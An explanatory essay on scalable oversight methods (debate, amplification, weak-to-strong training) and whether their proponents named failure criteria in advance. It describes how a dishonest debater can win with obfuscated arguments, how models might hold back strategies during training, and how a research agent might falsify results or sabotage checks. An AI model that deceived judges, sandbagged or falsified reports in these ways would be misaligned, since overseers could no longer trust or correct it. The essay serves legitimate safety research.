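# Success criteria set in advance, and research funding, for scalable oversight when the evidence is mixed

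## What are debate, amplification and weak-to-strong training, and what would it mean to test them?

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for helping a weaker supervisor give accurate feedback to a more capable AI system. Developers use feedback to shape much of a model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chat assistants, people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more common, so the outcome depends on the quality of the ratings. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate and amplification in 2018 and weak-to-strong training in 2023 for when people can no longer rate outputs well. Experiments on all three have given mixed results, so it is worth asking what results would lead anyone to abandon one of them.

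### A report that nobody has time to check

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a situation that an AI company might face. The paper was written mainly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models. In the example, the company keeps a research agent in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends it a question about how to build or train models. The agent works for perhaps twelve hours, does what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. A reviewer then has to judge whether the work is good. She can read the text and rerun an experiment or two, but she cannot spend two weeks on every report. Even if she did, she might miss errors if the agent is a better researcher than she is. The agent might also have falsified a result.

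Her verdict feeds back into training, so if she approves reports that look sound, training will produce reports that look sound. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that where raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in software, with a hypothetical assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human could reliably tell whether such code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

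*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from easier tasks that a person can demonstrate, such as labelling a picture. A person cannot perform a robot's backflip but can tell a good one from a bad one. The research report is harder to supervise than either, because even a finished answer with a full explanation may contain a flaw too subtle for the reviewer to find unaided.

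### One round of each method

In a round of **debate**, two AI systems receive the same question, in this example whether the report's main finding holds, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so training pushes each debater to raise its own chance of winning.

Suppose one debater tells the reviewer that the finding fails because test questions had leaked into the training data. The other replies that a filter removed them. The first points to a file that the filter skipped, which the reviewer opens. She has checked only the one point on which two capable opponents could not agree, rather than the whole report. The method assumes that in such a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat this as something to establish by experiment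 in each setting.

Irving and colleagues hope that a short exchange can settle a long question because of a result in the theory of computation. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below 1,024, and the judge can do sums and test a single number but cannot count them all. Alice must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one half is false too, and Bob names it. Alice splits that half again, and after ten splits one number remains, which the judge tests. With perfect play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one system's answer can settle problems in NP, the class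 whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. In the proof, the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge follows a procedure without error.

Experimenters use the word "debate" for several different games. In the 2018 version, each debater chooses its own answer, and the two may agree. Many later experiments instead assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. A result about one game may not hold for the others.

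Debate is usually compared with **consultancy**, which has no opposing debater. In the version that Michael and colleagues ran, a single expert has an even chance of being assigned the right answer or the wrong one. The expert argues for that answer, while the judge replies, asks questions, and decides when to stop and what to believe. The experimenters doubled the expert's length limit so that the judge would see as much argument per round as in a debate. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which the system misleads a rater who cannot tell.

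Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat because the expert is equally likely to be assigned the right or the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) observe in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a win over consultancy means that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Some experimenters therefore use open consultancy, in which the expert picks the answer it will defend, or compare debate with a judge who answers alone. A claim that debate helps means little unless it specifies which of these baselines was used.

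In **amplification**, the reviewer works with assistants instead of judging between opponents, as she does in debate. Under the scheme in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), she breaks the question of whether the finding holds into narrower ones, such as whether the figures in the results table match the logs and whether both systems in the comparison got the same computing time. Copies of the current model answer these questions, and she combines their answers into a verdict. Training then teaches the model to predict that verdict from the original question alone.

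At the start the model answers at random and the reviewer does all the useful work. With each round the copies get slightly better, so the reviewer and her copies together do too, and the model learns from them again. To save her time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers. If all goes well, the process ends with a model that approximates an enormous team of people like her, though it need not reason by splitting questions. The scheme depends on hard questions splitting into easier ones, and on small errors in the answers to those not adding up to a large error in the final answer.

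Debate and amplification both try to improve the supervision. **Weak-to-strong training** leaves the supervision poor and relies on the strong model to do better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues set it up in three steps, which one can follow with a task such as sorting research claims into sound and unsound:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. Its score is the weak score. It then labels a fresh batch of claims, mistakes included.
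2. Train a large model on those flawed labels. Its score is the weak-to-strong score.
3. Train the same large model, separately, on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling.

A student can beat its teacher here because a large model may already have a good notion of a sound claim from its earlier training on text, so that the labels need only point to it. The danger is that the student learns to predict what the teacher would say, errors and all. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

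PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

If the teacher scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its teacher. It doesn't show how large the gap between teacher and ceiling was, so scores of 60, 61 and 62 also give 0.5.

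### A gap that experimenters can still check

The strong ceiling in that formula requires correct labels, so someone must already know the answers. Tests of debate and amplification have the same requirement. The *capability gap* is how much more able the supervised system is than its supervisor on a given task. Oversight methods are meant for wide gaps, but an experiment has to measure whether the supervisor ended up right, and when the gap is wide there may be nobody who can tell. Researchers therefore run *small-gap experiments*, in which the supervised system is only modestly more able than its supervisor and someone can still work out the right answers.

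Mathematics and programming partly solve this problem, since a program can mark an answer however capable the model that gave it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics problems for this reason, but notes that if correct labels existed, one would train on them directly. A developer with such a marking program has little need of a judge, so the tasks that are easiest to test on tend to be the ones that need oversight least.

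The oldest way to simulate a more able system is to hide text from the judge. Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, so that knowing more stands in for thinking better. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters, which the debaters read and the judge did not. Each debater could show the judge at most 250 characters of the story per turn, so a round revealed less than 2 per cent of it. Because the stories are fiction, the judge could not fall back on general knowledge. The design is clean, but the gap between judge and debaters is artificial. It would disappear if the judge had the story and half an hour to read it, whereas nothing one could give the reviewer would make her the better researcher.

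Using smaller models as judges comes closer to creating a gap in ability. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker language models judge arguments by a stronger one. Some text was hidden from the judges in the reading tasks, but none in the mathematics, logic and science questions. The study took about five million model calls, far more judging than anyone could ask of people. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues widened the gap by giving a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge.

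When models fill both roles, researchers can also measure the gap in ability between them. Elasky and colleagues do this by having the debater and the judge each solve the problems alone. In one pair, the debater solved 73.7 per cent of a set of programming problems and the judge solved 65.2 per cent. In another, the figures were 62.5 and 12.5 per cent on abstract visual puzzles. That 50-point gap is large, but the puzzles still had an answer key. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) raises a separate worry, that a weak model may not make the same errors as a human judge.

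*Sandwiching* tests an oversight method with human participants. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into a research design. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts use the oversight method to get reliable work out of the model, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts grade the outcome. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model, and clinicians see the advice only at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same roles to software, with a user who can neither fully specify nor verify the program that a model writes for her.

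Sandwiching is attractive because it puts non-experts in the reviewer's position, unsure whether to believe a capable system, while someone else can check. Researchers often relax the design. Bowman and colleagues themselves used multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of expert graders, and let participants talk to the model but not retrain it. They accept that this limits what one can conclude.

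### What one experiment can bear on

Suppose that judges in such an experiment do better with debate than without. One may want to conclude any of three things from it:

- the method helps in this test;
- it helps when developers use it as a training signal;
- it works for systems far above human ability.

The claim that the method helps in this test is about particular models, questions and comparisons, and a well-run experiment can come close to settling it.

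The training claim needs different evidence, because a model in training adapts to whatever its judge rewards. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd protocol in which the judge believes whatever the model says. Current models mostly tell the truth on easy questions, so this judge would score very well, but it would be useless for training because it would reward false answers as readily as true ones. Kenton and colleagues say their 2024 paper offers no direct evidence on debate as a training method, because they did not train any models to debate. They thought it sensible to study first how the method behaves without training. In the 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues train one model to write solutions and to criticise them, while a weaker judge stays fixed. That design could produce evidence against the training claim, at least for mathematics.

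Safety depends on the claim about systems far above human ability, which takes much more to support. Buhl and colleagues list what a developer would have to defend before relying on debate for the research agent. Training must have brought the debaters close to their best play, and best play must be honest nearly all the time. The debaters must stay honest once the system is in use, and the setting must tolerate the errors that remain. These conditions in turn assume that the model does not hold back strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced, and that no debater can win with an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument whose flaw neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate in reasonable time. A gain in judge accuracy on questions with an answer key does not address most of these requirements, so Elasky and colleagues describe their experiment as a test of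 a narrower prerequisite.

Weak-to-strong training has a similar gap between its tests and its intended use. Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their set-up may be easier than the real problem. First, future models will probably represent human judgement very well, so they may copy their human teachers' mistakes more easily than today's large models copy a small model's mistakes. Second, today's models were trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tested tasks, which may make good performance easy to draw out. Nobody has written equivalent text for tasks beyond human ability.

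One argument is that the distance matters less than it seems. Kenton and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers may let each generation of models judge the next. No single step would then be large, and an experiment with neighbouring models would resemble real use. This argument deserves some weight, but it requires that errors shrink or at least stay level from one generation to the next, which no one-step experiment can check. If each judge lets through a few bad habits, later models could end up far from the first.

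### Saying in advance what would count as failure

Because the tests are so far from the conclusions people draw from them, both sides can explain away results they do not like. A sceptic can dismiss a positive result for debate by saying that the gap was small and the text was hidden from the judge. If debate does not help, a supporter can say that the models had too little practice; Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2024 that current models learn to answer questions and have seldom had to judge a debate. Both may well be right, but it is easy to find an explanation after seeing the result.

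Researchers and funders can commit themselves in advance in two ways. *Pre-registration* means publishing a study's hypothesis, measure, analysis and decision rule before anyone sees the data, so that the researchers cannot later pick the measure on which the method did best. A *failure criterion* is a result, named in advance, that would lead a proponent or funder to give up a method or cut it back. Either can exist without the other. A team may pre-register every detail of a debate experiment without saying what it would do after a null result, and a funder may announce what would change its mind without running a study.

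Advance statements vary widely in how firmly they bind the people who make them. We can grade them by whether they specify an observable result, a threshold, a date and a consequence.

A funder that says it will stop supporting debate if debate turns out not to scale has loosely stated a consequence, but has given no measure, threshold or deadline. It would be clearer what to look for if the funder said it would move half its debate budget elsewhere unless, by the end of 2027, human judges who read debates find planted errors in research reports at a rate at least ten percentage points higher than judges who work alone. Without the ten-point threshold, supporters and critics of debate could disagree about whether a one-point gain was a success. Without the date, the decisive experiment could always be the next one. And if the funder didn't commit to moving half the budget, it could publicly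 concede that debate had failed and keep funding it as before.

The four questions measure how far a statement commits its author, but a statement can pass all four and still be a poor test. For example, if the funder had asked for only a tenth of a point, it would have committed itself to almost nothing.

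## What results did proponents of debate and amplification say would count against them?

Proponents of debate named several signs of failure before anyone had run a large experiment, but they attached no number or deadline to any of them. Irving and colleagues gave the frankest list in the 2018 paper that proposed the method. They wrote that a debate must be reasonably short, and that by its last statement further argument should no longer move the judge. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side, "the model is not working". This is easy to measure by asking the judge for an opinion after each statement, but they did not say how many late swings would count as failure.

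They also distinguished ignorance from deception. Some questions are too hard to settle, and a debater who admits this and defends the admission does no harm, whereas one who wins by lying could do a lot. Debate would still be useless if debaters pleaded ignorance too often, but an experimenter can count how often they do. It is harder to count the cases where a debater should have pleaded ignorance but gave a confident answer, and the opponent was too weak to show that the confidence was unjustified.

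The 2018 paper comes close to setting a pass mark for experiments in which one debater has to lie. Irving and colleagues reasoned that if the honest debater wins against any liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play well will become honest. In the most favourable version of their own trial, which used images of handwritten digits, the liar still won on about 11 per cent of the images. They concluded that honesty had an advantage. That is a fair reading of a first attempt, but it is a weaker standard than beating any liar, and because they had set no threshold, they did not have to announce the change. They also listed remedies in case human judges proved too biased, such as majority votes, better selection and training. These are sensible, but they meant that a failure with one group of judges would not count as a failure of debate itself.

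A year later, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) called for experiments in which people play all the roles. Their intuition was that debate would lead a judge above some level of ability to truths she could not have found alone, but would magnify the biases of a judge below that level. They did not know whether people are above or below it.

Proponents were unusually welcoming of negative results, which would leave time to switch to other proposals or to press for policies that slow dangerous development. They also thought a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one, because in an experiment between people the liar may lose through lack of practice or a dislike of lying, and a trained AI system may have neither handicap. Their main worry was therefore that a method that does not work would pass the experiments. They said that researchers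 could give up on some types of question and stop AI systems from pretending to answer them. This is prudent, but it makes debate harder to refute, because researchers can always respond to a failure on one type of question by no longer using debate for it.

In one of the proponents' early informal trials, experts debated whether two classes of computational problem are probably equal. The layperson believed the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. The researchers then let the judge ask questions throughout, and in the next debate every judge picked the honest expert. A misunderstanding like that is not a good reason to drop a method, but the researchers had no rule for deciding whether a failure was due to the set-up or the method.

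These papers contain less about what would count against amplification. Irving and colleagues imply that it would struggle on questions where people cannot find subquestions sharp enough to expose a wrong answer. Researchers could look for such questions, but Irving and colleagues did not specify how many would show that the method fails. This assessment does not cover Christiano's own essays on amplification or the project descriptions of Ought, an organisation that had teams of people split up questions and reassemble the answers. The verdict for amplification would change if either set out firmer criteria for failure.

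The table lists the main statements and their grades on the four questions from the previous section. The last row covers the 2025 safety case by Buhl and colleagues.

| Statement | Observable result? | Threshold? | Date? | Consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues on debate: late statements still swing the judge, debaters plead ignorance too often, or lies succeed | Yes for swings, partly for ignorance and lies | None | None | None |
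| Irving and colleagues on amplification: people cannot find subquestions that expose a wrong answer | Partly | None | None | None |
| Irving and Askell: the winning strategy for a given judge and task is dishonest | Yes, if the debaters are skilled | Assumed to exist, no number | None | Loose: change methods, drop question types, or slow development |
| Buhl and colleagues: one of the safety case's assumptions fails | For some assumptions | Symbols without values | None | The argument for safety no longer holds |

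None of these documents is a pre-registration, and none gives a numerical threshold for failure. That was excusable in 2018, when no AI system could hold a debate in ordinary language and any number would have been a guess. By 2025 researchers had run several rounds of experiments and could have chosen a threshold with more confidence.

### A dishonest strategy that survived the repairs

The best evidence of how proponents respond to unfavorable results comes from a series of debates between people at OpenAI. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw nobody can find in a reasonable time, and said they had no fix.

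Most of the debates were about simple but counterintuitive physics questions. Michael and colleagues note that many came from the book *Thinking Physics*. The judges had passed a test of attention and critical reasoning and had got at least one easy physics question wrong. At first the dishonest debaters relied on familiar tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop each one. Some debaters were evasive, so the new rules made both sides state definite claims and then focused the debate on one of them. Others used an ambiguous word and chose its meaning later, so the rules let the opponent question one of the debater's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to the point where the word was introduced. With AI debaters, a saved copy of the debater would answer instead.

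Obfuscated arguments got past all of these rules. According to Barnes and Christiano, the dishonest debater builds one roughly as follows:

1. Take the answer to be defended, which may be false.
2. Pick a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Defend each of those two parts in the same way, and keep going.

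In the proponents' worked example from formal logic, exactly one claim is false at every stage. After two rounds of splitting there are four claims, each with a one in four chance of being the false one. After ten rounds there would be 1,024 claims. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is either, so questioning him doesn't help locate it.

The prime-counting game from the 2018 paper shows why this is so damaging. Bob beats a lying Alice only because he can count the primes himself, so he knows which half to name at each of the ten splits. If he knew Alice's total was false but couldn't count either half, he would have to guess at every split, and he would guess right all ten times in about one debate in a thousand. In the rest, the judge would arrive at a number about which Alice told the truth, and Alice would win.

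The honest debater can still protest that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases the judge sees a long chain of claims that one debater calls reliable and the other says probably contains a mistake, and nearly every step she checks is correct. The honest arguments in these experiments were also long, and two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half written out. At the ends of their branches, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about 4 percentage points (100 per cent against 96), so a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

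The honest debater may well be able to tell that the whole argument is suspicious, and she could attack it on that basis. But her reason may be that she has solved many physics problems and this approach feels messy. An expert can be right to trust such a feeling without being able to turn it into steps that a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate suits knowledge gained from step-by-step reasoning much better than knowledge gained by seeing many examples.

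As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, the strategy worked on every physics question they were studying. But Michael and colleagues describe the experiments as small in scale and built around tricky questions, with the aim of finding the limits of best play. No one had systematically shown the transcripts to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws. The debates are strong evidence that the strategy exists and that people can learn it. They are much weaker evidence about how often AI systems would find it in training, which Buhl and colleagues still listed as an open empirical question in 2025.

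### What Barnes and Christiano gave up

The finding also weakened much of the theoretical case for debate. The 2018 result covered all of PSPACE, and Barnes and Christiano had extended it to NEXP, a class in which even the written solution to a problem may be exponentially long. Both results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Nobody expected to build such debaters, but proponents hoped that clever AI systems would understand an enormous argument well enough to show the judge only the parts that mattered. Barnes and Christiano now called that hope "overly optimistic".

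Barnes and Christiano said that with realistic debaters, people can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, where a fast checker that can toss coins can verify a complete written proof. MA is closely related to NP, which a judge could already handle with a single adviser, so in this analogy most of the expected benefit of a second debater disappears. Debate might still let people check arguments too long to follow unaided, but only if the arguments were small compared with the computing power used in training, or robust enough to survive a few errors. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that meet neither condition.

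Amplification has the same weakness. The equivalent in the discussion of the post is splitting a question into parts, some of which the model does not know how to answer. A bad split that leads to a wrong answer can look just like a good one unless somebody examines the whole tree of subquestions.

The two researchers did not abandon debate, but they shifted to looking for ways to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying each case by argument. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes discussed how one such technique, imitative generalisation, could supplement debate. The technique is meant to cover the knowledge from patterns that debate handles badly. Proponents therefore found the problem themselves, published it without a solution, and withdrew a specific theoretical claim, which is better conduct than their loose advance statements required.

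### A narrower claim, or a retreat

By 2023, when OpenAI announced its Superalignment programme for systems much smarter than people, proponents were interpreting the finding about obfuscated arguments in two ways. One was that there had never been good reason to expect debate or amplification to scale indefinitely, and that obfuscated arguments would not get in the way for some time on useful tasks such as alignment research. The other was that indefinite scaling was unlikely without major conceptual progress, and that obfuscated arguments were a large part of the obstacle, but that there was little sign yet of a practical problem with modestly superhuman systems. Both interpretations shift the goal from systems far above human ability to systems slightly above it. A critic could reasonably suspect that proponents chose this goal because the finding had not yet ruled it out.

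Proponents' writing from before 2020 partly supports the narrower goal. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies only, and they did not expect debate to solve every problem. They wrote that a better theory would have to drop, among other things, the assumption of unlimited computing power. They also described a case, the simulation of a random process, in which practical systems probably could not learn the protocol that the theory allows. Barnes and Christiano add that Irving and others had raised the general problem of computationally intractable play years earlier. The human debates showed that a dishonest debater could create the problem on purpose, in ordinary language.

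Proponents also recorded their hopes. Irving and colleagues hypothesized in 2018 that best play in debate yields honest information "far beyond the capabilities of the human judge". They also wrote that, at least in theory, the limits would lie in the models and the ability to train them, not in the supervision. An obfuscated argument is a problem with the supervision, because the judge has no way to reward the honest debater even though she knows that the conclusion is false.

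It is fair to say that the evidence never justified a belief in indefinite scaling, but some people had hoped for it, and the 2020 finding did set the proposal back. The account that describes a large obstacle is closer to the documents. Its reassurance about the near term is weaker than it sounds, because the proponent who gave it also thought that most research on debate had dealt with more mundane practical problems. If few people had looked for obfuscated arguments in AI debates, the small number found is weak evidence that they are rare.

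The narrowing was reasonable, but it came after the result, and neither account specified how far above human ability the methods should still work. Two years later, Buhl and colleagues did better by limiting their safety case in writing to a slightly superhuman system that does AI research, on questions without value judgements, in a setting where a few mistakes are tolerable. A later failure within those limits would be much harder to explain away.

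### Prover-estimator debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addressed a problem with the original debate framework, in which the honest debater had to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. In the new protocols, the honest debater can always succeed with a polynomial number of steps, even when the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave randomly, a case the 2018 paper had left open.

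This did not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, and the essay *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why. A computation may be short in a form that an AI system can judge but far too long to write out in a form that a person can judge. Debaters then have to break the problem into parts repeatedly, following only one part each time. Natural protocols of this kind let a dishonest debater choose a breakdown in which nobody can tell which part is wrong. According to a summary from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the dishonest strategy takes little effort, while the honest opponent has to solve a much harder problem to answer it.

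The main theoretical reply is prover-estimator debate, published by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2025. One debater, the prover, breaks the argument for a conclusion into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. In older protocols, a debater who cannot point to the flaw loses or at best draws. The estimator can instead express doubt as a probability without claiming to know which step is wrong. Buhl and colleagues explain that the rewards are meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy for the prover.

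The protocol assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not change the overall answer. Suppose that a conclusion holds only if a thousand independent steps all hold. If each step is 99.99 per cent likely, the conclusion is about 90 per cent likely, but if each is 99.9 per cent likely, that falls to about 37 per cent. No estimator can reliably distinguish those two probabilities across a thousand steps, so an argument like this is unstable. A conclusion is stable if many separate lines of evidence support it and most of them could fail without overturning it.

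Barnes and Christiano drew a similar distinction in 2020, when they said that one could still trust an argument that stays correct unless it has many flaws. According to Buhl and colleagues, the new protocol returns no answer when a question is unstable, rather than an answer that might be a successful lie. Fragile arguments are still not safe to believe, but this is real progress by the standard of the 2018 paper. Its value depends on how many important questions are stable, and nobody knows how many of the research questions in the safety case are.

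The theory has other gaps. It is unclear whether efficient algorithms for the two debaters exist. The protocol also lacks the cross-examination that Barnes and Christiano used against ambiguity, so a prover might define the same term differently in different subclaims and make an invalid argument look valid. Buhl and colleagues hope later protocols can combine the two approaches.

### What would break the safety case

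The version of the safety case that UK AISI posted online summarises the argument in two steps. Debate, exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input together give a training signal that rewards the right behaviour. Continued training during use then keeps the system close to that behaviour, provided that a few errors can do little harm. The argument needs every part, so a bad result on any one assumption could break it. Buhl and colleagues do not give a number for any of these assumptions.

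An exploration guarantee is evidence that the models have not held back highly rewarded strategies, such as a good counterargument, during training. One proposed check is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward then falls significantly, the earlier training missed something. Buhl and colleagues do not define "significantly". They call this assumption a major gap and say that they don't know how to get robust guarantees. They believe that models deliberately holding back is the main danger at this step, but they call this "mostly a hunch".

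The assumption about obfuscated arguments would fail if debaters kept winning with false arguments in which neither side could find the flaw. To support the assumption, Buhl and colleagues want a mathematical proof that a debate gives nearly the same answer as an impossibly long process in which judges consider every argument and counterargument. A proof for prover-estimator debate would still rely on stability, which an experimenter could test by counting how many realistic research questions go unanswered. Buhl and colleagues say the protocol is not very useful if stability fails for a large fraction of these questions, but they don't define "large".

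The assumption of good human input is easier to test, at least in part. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, so the danger is systematic mistakes. Researchers can look for these by running trial debates in mathematics and comparing the verdicts with known answers. A persistent bias would count against the assumption, but judges who show no bias in mathematics might still be biased on research questions whose answers aren't known. A model that simulates people would also do most of the judging, and it must neither drift from their judgement nor deliberately misrepresent it. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know what level of systematic error would be low enough.

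The safety case comes closest to a usable threshold in its treatment of online training, which means retraining the system at regular intervals while it is in use. It claims that the share of wrong actions will stay below some limit, ε. Buhl and colleagues compare the number of bad actions expected at that rate with the number the system would need for successful sabotage. Suppose the research agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and needs 50 bad ones to get a false result past every check. An error rate of 0.1 per cent would give 10 bad actions on average, which leaves some margin. A rate of 1 per cent would give 100, so the argument would fail.

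A developer who filled in these figures would therefore have a failure criterion, but the figures are hard to fill in. People estimate the number of bad actions needed for sabotage by imagining attacks, and that number may fall as continued training makes the system more capable. Measuring the error rate requires someone who can recognise the errors, which is the problem that debate was supposed to solve. Planting errors would give an estimate, but only for the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

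Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and they present it mainly as a guide to what research is missing. Theirs is the most useful advance statement in the table because critics can see from it which parts of the argument to challenge.

### Can training reach the safe equilibrium?

In 2026 Irving and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus announced a new nonprofit, Sequent, to work on the theory of alignment. The founders write that a method like debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them. An equilibrium is a state in which neither debater can do better by changing strategy, and the theory aims to show that both debaters are honest there. The founders also say they will try to demonstrate obstacles to alignment as well as solutions. They chose to stay outside the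 AI companies partly so that they could say so loudly if they found only obstacles.

The statement gives a verdict and promises publicity, but it has no measure or deadline. The worry dates back to at least 2018, when Irving and colleagues described a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. They knew of no theory that guaranteed stable training.

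Their digits experiment did not address this, because its debaters did not learn. They searched through possible moves with full access to the judge, which approximates best play. The game is therefore a good starting point for testing whether training can reach the equilibrium. One could train debaters on it by self-play and compare how often the honest debater wins with how often it wins under search. If the trained debaters fell well short, and neither more computing power nor different training methods and random starting points closed the gap, then training would be failing to reach an equilibrium that is known to be mostly honest. Planting lies at intervals would show whether the debaters had forgotten how to expose them.

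A failure there might only show that the wrong algorithm had been used on a toy game, so the test would have to move on to debates in language, where nobody can compute best play. The fallback is the check from the safety case, which freezes one debater and trains a new opponent against it. A large fall in the frozen debater's reward would show that the pair had not been near equilibrium. A small fall is harder to interpret, because the new opponent may also be holding back.

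Sequent's condition also depends on what counts as practical training. Without a limit on computing power and time, no number of failed training runs could show that the equilibrium can't be reached, because a supporter could always ask for a longer run. A single success would show that it can be reached in that game. For the condition to count against debate, someone would have to set that limit before the first run.

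## What did proponents of weak-to-strong training and the laboratories commit to?

Proponents of weak-to-strong training wrote much more about what success would require than about what would make them stop. The large laboratories did the same in their public plans for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. The nearest thing to a failure criterion for weak-to-strong training is a sentence in an appendix, where Burns and colleagues wrote that if their findings never proved useful for current models, this would suggest the research was on the wrong track.

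Their example of a useful result was getting GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to follow instructions with supervision only from a model at the level of the older GPT-3. An experimenter could check that. But "never" has no deadline, so a supporter can always wait for the next model. They also warned that usefulness today would not be enough to show that the method works on superintelligent systems.

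### Where the test is easier than the real problem

Burns and colleagues acknowledged two ways their set-up may make the method look more effective than it is, and they ran a small experiment on each. One is that future models may copy people's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. In the main experiments, larger students copied their teachers' errors less than smaller students did, which helped the results but may not happen with human teachers.

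To see how much this matters, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by ending every question with a sentence that gave the teacher's answer as an opinion and asked what the student thought. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With a version of training that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, it fell from about 0.8 to about 0.05. The test is extreme, since no human supervisor would write her answer into the question, but it shows that nearly all of the benefit can disappear when the teacher is easy to copy.

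The other worry is that the student's training text probably included similar tasks, which will not be true for superhuman skills. To test a case where the student's training had not included the answers, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise a vision model that had learned from unlabelled pictures. The student recovered roughly half of the gap. This is somewhat reassuring, although people can still classify pictures easily.

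Proponents of weak-to-strong training proposed further checks, such as having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models and seeing whether the results resemble those from the original set-up. They did not say how large a difference would make them stop trusting that set-up.

They also listed the assumptions behind any plan that relies on the method, and said that nobody should take these as true by default. One is that a model that has only learned to predict text has no long-term goals and so no reason to deceive anyone. Another is that moderately superhuman models will be available for long enough to help align much stronger ones. A third is that the method might only need to bridge a gap of about four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Their own models spanned seven orders of magnitude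 of training compute, so they could already test gaps of about four. They did not state the lowest acceptable PGR for such a gap, which would have given them a failure criterion.

### What would count as a solution

Burns and colleagues said they could not fully specify what would convince them that the problem was solved. They expected to need tests closer to the real situation, methods that keep working as models improve, and a scientific understanding of when and why the methods work. High benchmark scores alone would not justify the trust that superhuman models require.

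Some of what Burns and colleagues wanted is concrete. They proposed testing whether a reward model produced by weak-to-strong training, which scores outputs in place of a human rater, holds up when a developer trains another model to get high scores from it. That other model might find outputs that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. They also wanted a way to estimate a student's error rate without correct labels, because a developer would need one in real use. Both are good tests, but they gave no passing mark for either.

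OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong training was part of its Superalignment programme. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, set the goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use it to help align superintelligence. According to a footnote, OpenAI would also have to persuade the community of machine learning and safety researchers, by evidence and argument, that it had succeeded.

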